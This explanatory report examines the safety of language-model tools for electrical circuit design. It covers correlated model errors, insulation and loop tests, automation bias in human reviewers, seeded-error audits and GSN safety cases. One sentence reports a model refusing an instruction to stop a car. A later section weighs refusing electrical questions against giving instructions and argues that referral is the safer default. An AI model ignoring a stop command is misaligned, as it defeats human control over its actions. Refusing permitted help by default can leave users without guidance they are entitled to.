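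A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For the stairwell light, an engineer might first write that the light is on only when there is motion or someone has pressed the button. The tool rejected this property because a timer correctly keeps the light on for 20 seconds after the motion stops. That mistake is harmless because the rejection exposes it, but a property that is too weak would pass, and the engineer would have proved the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues add that their tool could miss a defect it shares with the compiler they used as a reference. It also accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public repositories. A proof about the program also cannot reveal that an installer has connected the door sensor to the wrong terminal.

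### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking another model whether a design is safe costs almost nothing, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

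**chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

If one model accepts 5% of bad designs, the other accepts 10%, and their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both would accept the same bad design in 0.5% of cases. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' text answers, which would raise that figure to 2.1%. The second model would then accept about 43% of the bad designs that the first had accepted, instead of 10%.

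In one study, 15 open models judged fixed true-or-false claims, and in the worst case 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. According to the study, errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written, which is how most firms would use a second model.

Choosing a model from a different family helps less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using two methods of reading their internal signals. With the first method, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the second, the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

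*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives the result closest to code questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not show which one was right.

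Adding more models to a panel provides little extra information when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correction used for related test cases to a panel of nine models. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so they carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. The questions were about how one sentence relates to another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of those errors may be defensible readings.

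Mathematics does not have that ambiguity. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model failed the same 5.2% of them. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, but it suggests that checking models two at a time understates how often they all fail together.

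Nobody has published such figures for wiring, so a firm has to measure its own by planting errors, as it does when testing a model used as a marker. Until it has done so, it should stop a job when the models disagree, and it should not count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

The firm can also look for contradictions, which reveal errors without an answer key. It can ask a model in separate requests whether 6 AWG is thick enough for a circuit and whether it is too thin. If the model answers yes to both, one answer is wrong. If it answers "thick enough" and "not too thin", both answers may still be wrong, and this check can't detect that.

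### Tests on the finished circuit

Instrument tests are the last chance to catch a mistake before anyone uses the circuit. BS 7671 requires inspection and testing before a new installation goes into service. The NEC has no comparable list of tests for an ordinary house circuit, so an American firm can't assume anyone will run such tests.

In a continuity test with the power off, the tester measures a conductor's resistance from end to end to show that it is unbroken. Joining the line and earth conductors at the far end lets the tester measure their combined resistance.

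An **insulation resistance** test applies a raised voltage, usually 500 volts, between conductors that should be separate and measures how much current leaks between them. NICEIC's *Test sequence for periodic inspection* (2024) explains that this test must come after the continuity test, because a break in a conductor would leave part of it untested.

**Polarity.** This confirms that the line conductor goes to the right terminals, and that switches and breakers interrupt it and not the neutral.

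**Earth-fault loop impedance.** The path of an earth-fault current, out along the line and back through the earth, must have an impedance low enough for the breaker to trip quickly. IET's *Minimizing unnecessary live testing for initial verification*, written for the previous amendment of BS 7671, recommends measuring the part outside the building once and adding the resistance of each circuit's own line and earth conductors. A direct measurement usually gives a lower value because it includes parallel paths, such as a metal water pipe, which could hide a poor earth conductor.

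To check a residual-current device (RCD), the tester creates a leakage at the device's rated current, and an ordinary RCD must disconnect within 300 milliseconds. According to the IET, BS 7671 doesn't require a test of breakers or arc-fault devices.

The entries below follow from what each instrument measures. "Sometimes" means the error changes the reading but is revealed only if the tester knows what reading to expect or the circuit is already close to its limit.

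| Dangerous error | Continuity | Insulation resistance | Polarity | Loop impedance | RCD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth conductor missing | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless there is a parallel path | No |
| Line and neutral swapped | Sometimes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nail through the insulation | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cable run too long for the breaker to trip quickly | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | No |
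| RCD too slow | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Breaker rated too high for the cable | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Cable too thin for a continuous load | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| High-resistance joint in the line conductor | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| High-resistance joint in the neutral | No | No | No | No | No |

### How an undersized cable passes

Suppose a model designs a British circuit for a 32-ampere car charger and specifies 2.5 mm² cable on a 32-ampere breaker. The cable runs for 20 metres inside an insulated wall, where its ampacity is only about 20 amperes, so it will overheat whenever the car charges for long. The installer follows the design exactly, and the tester records these results:

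| Test | Reading | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity, line plus earth | 0.39 ohms | Conductors unbroken |
| Insulation resistance | Over 200 megohms | At least 1 megohm |
| Polarity | Correct | Correct |
| Loop impedance | 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74 ohms | At most 1.37 ohms, or about 1.1 when the cable is cold |
| RCD | Trips in 25 milliseconds | Within 300 milliseconds |

The circuit passes everything, because the cable has not yet carried its load and is still undamaged.

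A correct 6 mm² cable would give a continuity reading of about 0.21 ohms. If the design specified 6 mm² and the installer used something thinner, an alert tester could notice the difference. Here the design specifies 2.5 mm², and 0.39 ohms is the expected reading for 20 metres of that cable. Electrical tests can reveal that an installer departed from the design, but rarely that the design was wrong. SparkyFacts' *Initial Verification*, a trade guide, accordingly lists correct cable size under visual inspection rather than testing. The inspector has to know the load and the route and repeat the calculation to judge whether the size is correct.

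### What breakers and RCDs leave uncovered

The breaker doesn't protect the cable in this example, because both were chosen in the same faulty design. A 20-ampere breaker would have tripped soon after the car began to charge, which would have been a nuisance but would have protected the cable. The rule checker should therefore compare the breaker with the cable as well as with the load.

Breakers limit the damage from short circuits and from overloads above their rating, and RCDs cut off most shocks to earth. Neither detects a high-resistance joint, and the standard tests can easily miss one too.

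A joint that adds 0.1 ohms to the line conductor raises the loop impedance in the example from 0.74 to 0.84 ohms, which still passes. The limit is much higher where an RCD provides the fault protection. The IET calculates it at 7,283 ohms for a 30-milliampere device. If the joint is in the neutral, the loop test does not detect it, because fault current returns through the earth. The IET's minimum list of tests for a typical house requires a continuity test of the live conductors only on ring circuits. A car charger normally has its own circuit, so the list would not normally require that test for one. An arc-fault device will not respond to a joint that runs hot without arcing. A joint can also work loose months after the tests.

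Tightening every terminal with a torque screwdriver prevents many bad joints. The installer can also run the charger at full current for an hour and check the terminals with a thermal camera, which may reveal a bad joint that every standard test missed. But the camera cannot show a cable buried in insulation, so an undersized one can still go unnoticed unless someone recalculates the circuit from the actual load and route.

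## Review by electricians and use by householders

Firms that use a language model for electrical design usually promise that a qualified person will check its output. If the model specifies an undersized cable, that person may be the only safeguard, because the cable will pass the electrical tests.

Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, a paper on language models in systems engineering, points out that safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. An electrician who can confirm from the table that 4 AWG is right doesn't need to know why a model proposed it. Ji also wants a named person to answer for every statement in the engineering record, which gives electricians good reason to check carefully, since they could lose their licences. Using models may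 also free up time for checking. Construction Dive argues that engineers who spend less time on repetitive paperwork can spend more on field checks.

All of this depends on the electrician noticing the errors. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a review of the rules for such tools, names human oversight as the main control but adds that it fails "wherever it is specified without being sized". The assurance that "a qualified person will check it" has this flaw, because it adds a reviewer to the latent-fault formula without giving a figure for the share of errors the reviewer misses.

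### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. An electrician might wrongly approve 6 AWG wire because the tool suggested it, or never check for a missing RCD because the tool didn't list it as a defect.

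Phillips (2024), in *A.I. and Electrical Safety*, describes someone who used an online app to calculate the energy of a possible arc flash, an explosive discharge between conductors. The result was in the thousands of calories per square centimetre. Basic protective clothing is rated for 8 to 12, and even extreme cases call for about 140. Phillips, an engineer who trains people in electrical safety, reran the calculation with the same data and got about 10. The user replied that the original figure must be correct because it came from an online app.

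Phillips also asked an AI program for an article on testing transformers. The article looked authoritative to a non-expert, but if readers could not switch the transformer off, it told them to verify that no voltage was present, which is impossible while the transformer is still on.

### How many errors professionals miss

No controlled study appears to have tested how electricians, or anyone else in construction, review AI output that contains known errors. Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues surveyed construction professionals and reported early signs of automation bias, but a survey cannot measure how often reviewers miss errors. The best experiments on reviewing AI output were done with doctors.

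The closest study to an electrician's review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, but 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. If a firm's electricians missed errors at that rate, the limit of one dangerous error in 1,000 designs, which assumes that reviewers miss 10%, would tighten to about one in 6,700.

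Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer skin-disease questions alone and then showed them a model's answer with its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer. Whether they did so seems to have depended on the citations. Physicians who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, wiring tools also cite clauses, and an electrician could similarly accept the wrong cable size because the tool attached a genuine clause to it.

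Training people about AI does not reliably prevent them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The score covers all six cases, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

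Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following wrong AI advice was 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for American military cadets. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation is a favourable case, though, because a reviewer can compare the note with what someone said.

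None of these figures can be taken as the rate at which electricians miss errors. A charger circuit should be easier to check than a reply to a patient, because a reviewer can rework the cable size from a table in minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify, which suggests that electricians will miss more errors on crowded drawings than on single circuits.

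However, the experiments made errors common, in four of 18 drafts or three of six cases. If a design tool makes one dangerous error in 1,000 designs, an electrician who reviews 20 a day will meet one about every ten weeks. People miss things more often when they are rare. In a 2005 visual-search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images and 30% of those that appeared in 1% of images. Electricians also get little feedback, because a cable they approved that is too thin may run hot for years before anyone finds out.

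### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing designs with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many of the flawed designs the reviewers reject.

1. Someone outside the review team takes correct designs and puts one dangerous error into each, copying mistakes that the tool made in testing.
2. The planted designs enter the normal queue, in the normal format and with normal deadlines. Reviewers know that the firm does this, but not when.
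3. A coordinator keeps the list and withdraws each planted design after review, so that none reaches an installer.
4. The firm counts a catch only if the reviewer found the planted error. It also counts how many sound designs the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

The planted errors must include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. People also have trouble noticing that something is absent. In a wiring test, the equivalent would be a design with no earth conductor, or one that leaves out the correction for thermal insulation.

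A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. If reviewers miss 6 of 60, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 19%. At a 19% miss rate, the tool's permitted rate of dangerous errors is about 0.05%, down from 0.1% at a 10% miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss no more than 10%, the firm needs 29 planted errors of each type with none missed, or 46 of each type with one missed.

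If one design in every 50 is planted, an electrician who reviews 20 designs a day sees two planted ones a week, so reviewing 46 of them takes 23 weeks. Pooling results from five reviewers cuts that to about five weeks but can hide a weak reviewer. If four of them miss 2% of the planted designs and the fifth misses 42%, the average miss rate is still 10%.

Seeding designs with errors also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers look harder when they expect to find something. If a tool goes wrong in one design in 1,000, planting an error in one design in 50 makes errors about 20 times as common. The measured catch rate therefore holds only while the seeding continues, which is a good reason never to stop. Airports do much the same when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

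### Reading the model's answer first or calculating first

An electrician can read the model's design and look for mistakes, or size the circuit independently and then compare the two results. Reading the design is faster, but sizing the circuit independently should be the better check because the electrician reaches an answer before the model's can influence it.

Earlier research supports this in general. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced shoppers who read them before customer reviews more than shoppers who read them afterwards. The reviews had the same influence in either order.

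The most direct comparison seems to favor seeing the model's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a model's diagnosis first or to write their own first. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be chance, while physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second. But the researchers had not planted errors in the model's answers, and the model alone scored close to 90%, so following it usually helped. The trial did not measure how well either order works on the rare occasions when the model is wrong, which is when a safety check matters.

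Calculating first is not enough. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, and they still abandoned 17 correct answers. How the reviewer handles a disagreement matters as much as calculating first. An electrician who gets 4 AWG when the model gives 6 AWG should not be able to switch to the model's answer with a click, but should recheck the code table or consult a colleague, and record why one of the answers was wrong.

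The model must not see the electrician's answer either. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, but it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when they were in the prompt, compared with 3% when they were not. An ordinary program can compare the electrician's cable size with the model's without showing either answer to the other party. It should also hide the model's answer until the electrician has entered one, since six of the 43 physicians who were meant to work alone first did not follow the procedure throughout.

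The electrician also has to start from the original job details, not from a form that the model filled in. Even then, the comparison will miss a mistake that the electrician and the model both make, such as using the 75 °C column for NM-B cable.

If an electrician sizes every circuit anyway, the model saves little time. This hardly matters for a single car charger, because the calculation takes a few minutes and the model serves as a second opinion. For an office building with 200 circuits, recalculating them all could take most of the time saved. A reasonable compromise is for electricians to size some circuits themselves before reading the model's answer. These would be every circuit with a continuous load, a cable route through a hot space or a small margin, plus a random sample of the rest. Seeding errors in the other circuits then shows how much the electricians miss when they only read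 the model's work.

### Busy weeks and apprentices

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 38 of 560 AI-assisted readings (about 7%). This happened about as often with a time limit as without one, but the estimates made under time pressure were further from the truth. In wiring, a cable two sizes too thin is far more dangerous than a cable one size too thin. A firm should therefore plant some of its test errors in the busiest weeks and limit how many designs one person reviews in a day.

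Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Electricians gain experience by doing the work, so apprentices who rely on AI may not gain enough of it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. An apprentice who has approved 500 charger designs without sizing one may also have learned little, and in ten years may be the firm's qualified reviewer. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among electricians.

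Language models can take over more of an electrician's work than calculators did, so the trade's survival after calculators may not show that the worry about models is exaggerated. Someone with a calculator still has to work out the wiring method, the temperature along the route and how many cables run together, whereas a model that reads the customer's message does that too. If apprentices size the circuit by hand before they see the model's answer, the safety check also trains them, but it takes hours that a contractor bidding on price would rather not pay for.

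### What goes wrong when householders ask

A householder usually has nobody to review a model's answer and is poorly equipped to review it alone. They may not know which facts matter, so they leave out details such as loft insulation or a warm socket. They cannot tell a sound answer from one that is plausible but wrong. They may also lack the instruments to detect a mistake. For example, a lamp plugged into a new socket lights up even if the earth is not connected.

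The best evidence again comes from medicine. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* in which members of the public took medical scenarios to chatbots. Participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to hospital. When the researchers gave the same models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. A control group that used its usual sources did no worse than the chatbot users.

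Much of the loss came from the conversation between the participants and the model. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," said Andrew Bean, one of the researchers. Two participants described the same dangerous headache. One called it the worst they had ever had and was told to go to the emergency room, while the other left that out and was told to take aspirin. A householder who reports that a breaker "keeps tripping" but doesn't mention a burning smell could get an equally mild reply.

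OpenAI objected that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT, and newer models may well ask better questions. A supplier that wants to sell a wiring assistant to the public should test this by giving each of a group of householders a realistic fault and scoring what they decide to do, because a high score for the model alone does not predict their decisions.

The model also makes mistakes of its own. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 replies from four chatbots and rated 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those models are now well over a year old.

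*Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's report for the consumer group Which?, describes a survey of 4,189 British adults in which about half of AI users, and two-thirds of frequent users, trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent. Which? also asked six tools how to invest a £25,000 tax-free savings allowance, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice on investing the full sum. Householders often build false assumptions into their questions. For example, someone who asks which 40-ampere breaker to fit because a 32-ampere one keeps tripping is assuming that the breaker is at fault, and a tool that only answers the question helps them overload the cable.

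### Refuse, explain, instruct or refer

A supplier has four basic choices when a member of the public asks about electrical work. The table shows how they apply to someone who wants to replace a cracked socket.

| Choice | What the user gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A statement that the tool does not help with electrical work | The user looks elsewhere and keeps using the cracked socket |
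| Explain without instructing | Why the crack is dangerous, what the earth does, and what can go wrong | A confident user treats the explanation as a method |
| Give steps with stop conditions | A procedure, with signs that mean the user must stop | The user does not recognise a sign, or ignores it |
| Refer to an electrician | Advice to stop using the socket, and what to tell the electrician | The user cannot afford one and does the job anyway |

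The case against refusing electrical questions is that people will find instructions elsewhere. Robert Wachter, a physician interviewed by Riddle, argues that a chatbot's medical advice is much better than nothing, and better than a second cousin's. Professional help is expensive in both medicine and electrical work. Other sources of electrical advice can be dreadful, such as the online guides to burning patterns into wood with electricity. The hobby has killed five people in Ontario in the past few years, according to the Electrical Safety Authority. A chatbot that refuses every electrical question also withholds warnings that might stop someone from trying something dangerous.

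The same deaths support the opposite case, because clear steps make a job look suitable for amateurs. A chatbot may encourage people more than a video does, because it can answer each new doubt and adapt the method to the parts the user has bought. The control group's results in the *Nature Medicine* trial also weaken the claim that a chatbot is better than the alternatives, at least for the models tested.

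A supplier could find out which effect is larger by randomly giving some users only a referral and others an explanation with a referral, then asking them a month later who did the work. Both replies are defensible, so neither group would be worse off for taking part.

Until someone does this, the choice should depend on the job. Whatever the policy on DIY, anyone who reports smoke, a burning smell or a shock should be told immediately to keep away from the fault, switch off the power at the main switch if it is safe to reach, and call for help.

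Steps with stop conditions suit jobs where the user doesn't have to open anything and can recognise every sign without an instrument. If an RCD keeps tripping, a householder can unplug all the appliances, reset it, and plug them back in one at a time. They should stop and call an electrician if it trips with nothing plugged in, or if anything is warm or smells burnt. If a tool refuses to explain this, someone might take the cover off the fuse box instead.

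For new circuits, car chargers and fuse boxes, the tool should explain the work and refer the householder to an electrician, even where the law allows householders to do it themselves, because the worst mistakes stay hidden without test instruments. Replacing a socket is a harder case because the job is common and lawful in England, though unlawful for an unlicensed person in Queensland, and instructions are widely published. Giving steps for this job is defensible only if the user has a proper voltage tester and knows how to prove that it works before and after using it. The tool cannot confirm either, so referral is the safer default.

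Developers have to design models deliberately to refer users to professionals. Which? was surprised at how rarely the tools it tested recommended a professional on legal and financial questions, although Google said that Gemini does so on sensitive topics. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI, told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor. Similarly, before or after an electrician's visit, a model can help a householder with tasks in which a mistake is unlikely to start a fire, such as describing the fault, understanding the quote and asking for the right certificate.

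## Making the safety case, approving the tool and monitoring it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a tool is acceptably safe for a stated use. A firm with a good test result, a working calculator and careful reviewers may still need one to bring these together and decide whether to approve its charger tool. The claim is what the firm wants to establish, for example that the tool almost never leaves an undersized cable in a wall. The evidence might be a report on 6,000 test cases. Because the report covers only those cases, the firm must also argue that they resemble the jobs it gets.

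### Drawing an argument and defeating it

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams. Its rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. Arrows lead down from it to narrower claims and finally to circles, called solutions, which refer to the evidence. A parallelogram holds the strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to the ones below it. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds and any assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A hollow diamond marks a claim that has no support yet.

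A GSN diagram lets a critic see which step of an argument to attack, but SCSC stresses that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true. The 2021 version of GSN added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything the challenge defeats.

Suppose a critic discovers that the 6,000 test cases are really 600 circuits, each worded in ten ways. The report is accurate, but related cases support a much weaker bound on the error rate than independent ones, so the critic should put the cross on the arrow from the report to the claim, not on the report itself. SCSC warns that people can easily challenge sound evidence when the fault is in what the author infers from it. The firm can dispute the challenge, perhaps by showing that the tool's errors vary as much between wordings as between circuits. If it can't, it must test more circuits or make a weaker claim.

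### When another company built the model

The best-known method for building a safety case around machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), also from York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set out its six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and illustrate them with a road-sign detector. They say they had traditional machine learning such as image classifiers in mind, rather than large language models. The method assumes that the developer chooses the training data and trains the model, but a wiring firm that rents a model does neither. The right-hand column below is an inference about how much of each stage such a firm can do.

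| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | What a firm renting a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the system, its surroundings and the hazards | All of it, through the permitted task and the list of dangerous errors |
| 2. Requirements | Turns system safety requirements into requirements for the model | All of it, e.g. "record the wiring method correctly or leave it blank" |
| 3. Data | Justifies the data for training and testing | Only the test cases |
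| 4. Learning | Justifies the type of model and how it was trained | Compare the models on sale and record why it chose one |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently on unseen data | Test from outside, without access to the model's internals |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the finished system and monitors it | All of it, if the supplier keeps the version fixed |

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes the safety of general models ("upstream") from the safety of particular applications ("downstream"). The wiring firm works downstream and has to make up for the gaps in stages 3 and 4 with other evidence. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that choosing the model and monitoring it in use matter more when the deployer has so little access.

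Feakins and colleagues also tried to write the safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands through a language model. They gave four models the same 30 commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some of the more capable models took many seconds to reply, which is too slow for steering. The team left parts of their GSN diagram incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. Leaving those gaps visible sets a useful precedent. If a wiring firm can't complete a part of its own diagram that the top claim depends on, it has a reason to refuse the tool.

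York has since developed a broader method, the BIG Argument, which builds on AMLAS and two other methods. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, it also supports the safe deployment of frontier models. The charger tool needs a much smaller safety argument.

### A worked approval

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The tool combines a conventional calculator and rule checker with a model that reads the electrician's message.

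| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the permitted task, version 3 of the tool leaves at most 10 latent faults per 100,000 designs |
| Context (the permitted task) | The firm's licensed electricians use it for one permanently wired charger of up to 48 amperes in a house, under the 2023 NEC without local amendments. They supply all six form entries, and a second electrician checks every design |
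| Assumption | Next year's jobs will resemble last year's, from which the firm drew its test cases |
| Strategy | Multiply the rate of dangerous errors that pass the calculator by the share that reviewers and electrical tests miss |
| Evidence on the tool | 6,000 different circuits, with one dangerous error left after the calculator and rule checker |
| Evidence on reviewers | 60 planted errors, with one missed |
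| Evidence on electrical tests | None claimed, because an undersized cable passes them |

To measure what the calculator adds, the firm also had the model size the same 6,000 circuits alone, and it made 48 dangerous errors. The calculator and rule checker removed 47 of them, a coverage of 98%. Coverage is this high only because few of the model's errors came from misread messages.

In the remaining case, the cable run began in conduit and ended in NM-B, and the model recorded only the conduit. The firm therefore removes mixed runs from the permitted task. It still counts the error, because dropping a case after seeing the result would make the tool look better than it did in the test.

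With one error in 6,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.093%. With one miss in 60, reviewers could be missing as many as 8.9% of the errors that reach them. Each of these bounds has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%. The planted errors were all ones that the calculator passes, since reviewers never see the designs it blocks. The firm can then work out the upper limit:

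**100,000 designs × 0.093% × 8.9% × 100% missed by electrical tests = about 8 latent faults**

The formula leaves out the calculator's 98% coverage because the 0.093% already includes the calculator's effect, and multiplying by the coverage would count the same protection twice.

Eight is below the limit of 10. The firm checks each common type of job against the limit for that type in the same way, finds no problem, and approves the tool for supervised use.

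Now suppose a new subsidy doubles the firm's orders, and each reviewer goes from 20 designs a day to 40. In the next round of planted errors, reviewers miss 9 of 60. Their true miss rate could now be as high as 27%, which raises the upper limit on latent faults to about 25 per 100,000. The firm has to refuse the tool or suspend it, even though the model, the calculator and the test result have not changed.

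One error in 6,000 and nine misses in 60 give a best estimate of 2.5 latent faults per 100,000, well within the limit. But the top claim was that the evidence rules out more than 10, and it no longer does. The firm can restore the claim fairly cheaply by capping reviewers at 20 designs a day and measuring their catch rate again.

### Language models as authors and critics of safety cases

Safety cases take a long time to write and check. One for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write 960 reviews of four existing cases, and a human assessor rated the results.

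The models found some real gaps. In the safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 found that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence and suggested what to add. Gemini reported the same gap but also flagged a second claim with the same label, which did have evidence. The models did not consistently find claims that a case's authors had marked as unfinished, and sometimes found none, although this is the kind of gap an approver most needs a reviewer to notice.

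The models' average ratings of the cases looked similar, but the models agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict. Agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Detailed instructions made the reviews more useful, although the models still reported documents as missing when nobody had given them those documents. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

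Models may be more helpful for suggesting challenges, or "defeaters", because a person can easily discard a bad suggestion. But checking the suggestions is slow. In earlier work, two safety experts had to go through them by hand, according to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), which tries to automate that step on two cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

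*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about safety cases and defeaters. Models produced useful drafts quickly, but they missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and left assumptions unstated. Many studies used published examples, which the models may have seen in training. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want every generated item to link to its source and record which expert accepted it.

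A wiring firm has good reason to follow that advice, since *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that readers may struggle to tell a generated case from one written by a person. The charger tool's case is short enough for an electrician and a manager to write in an afternoon. They can then ask a model for 20 reasons why the argument might fail, but the model inside the tool should not judge whether the tool is safe.

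### Releasing the tool in stages

The approval is based on test cases and planted errors, and real jobs may involve problems that these didn't cover. A firm can limit the damage by releasing the tool in three stages. The thresholds below are again illustrative.

| | Silent comparison | Supervised use | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The tool sizes 500 real jobs, but its designs go only to a log | The tool designs 2,000 circuits for chargers of up to 32 amperes in visible conduit | The tool designs every job within the permitted task |
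| Human work | Electricians design the jobs as usual | A second electrician sizes each circuit before seeing the tool's design | A second electrician checks each design |
| Entry evidence | Written task, list of dangerous errors, fixed model version | Approved safety case and a completed silent comparison | No unresolved stop, catch rate measured at normal workload, successful recall drill |
| Stop conditions | Three dangerous errors that pass the calculator | One dangerous error in a finished circuit, or any unannounced change to the model | The same, or a catch rate too low to support the top claim |
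| Who decides | The licensed electrician responsible for designs | That electrician and a safety manager, who must agree | A director, after someone outside the project has challenged the case |

In the silent comparison, another electrician checks every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, since the tool and the electrician can make the same mistake. Sometimes the tool will be right and the electrician wrong, and the firm must then correct the live job, even though nobody was supposed to be using the tool yet. The comparison also measures the error rate of the firm's own staff.

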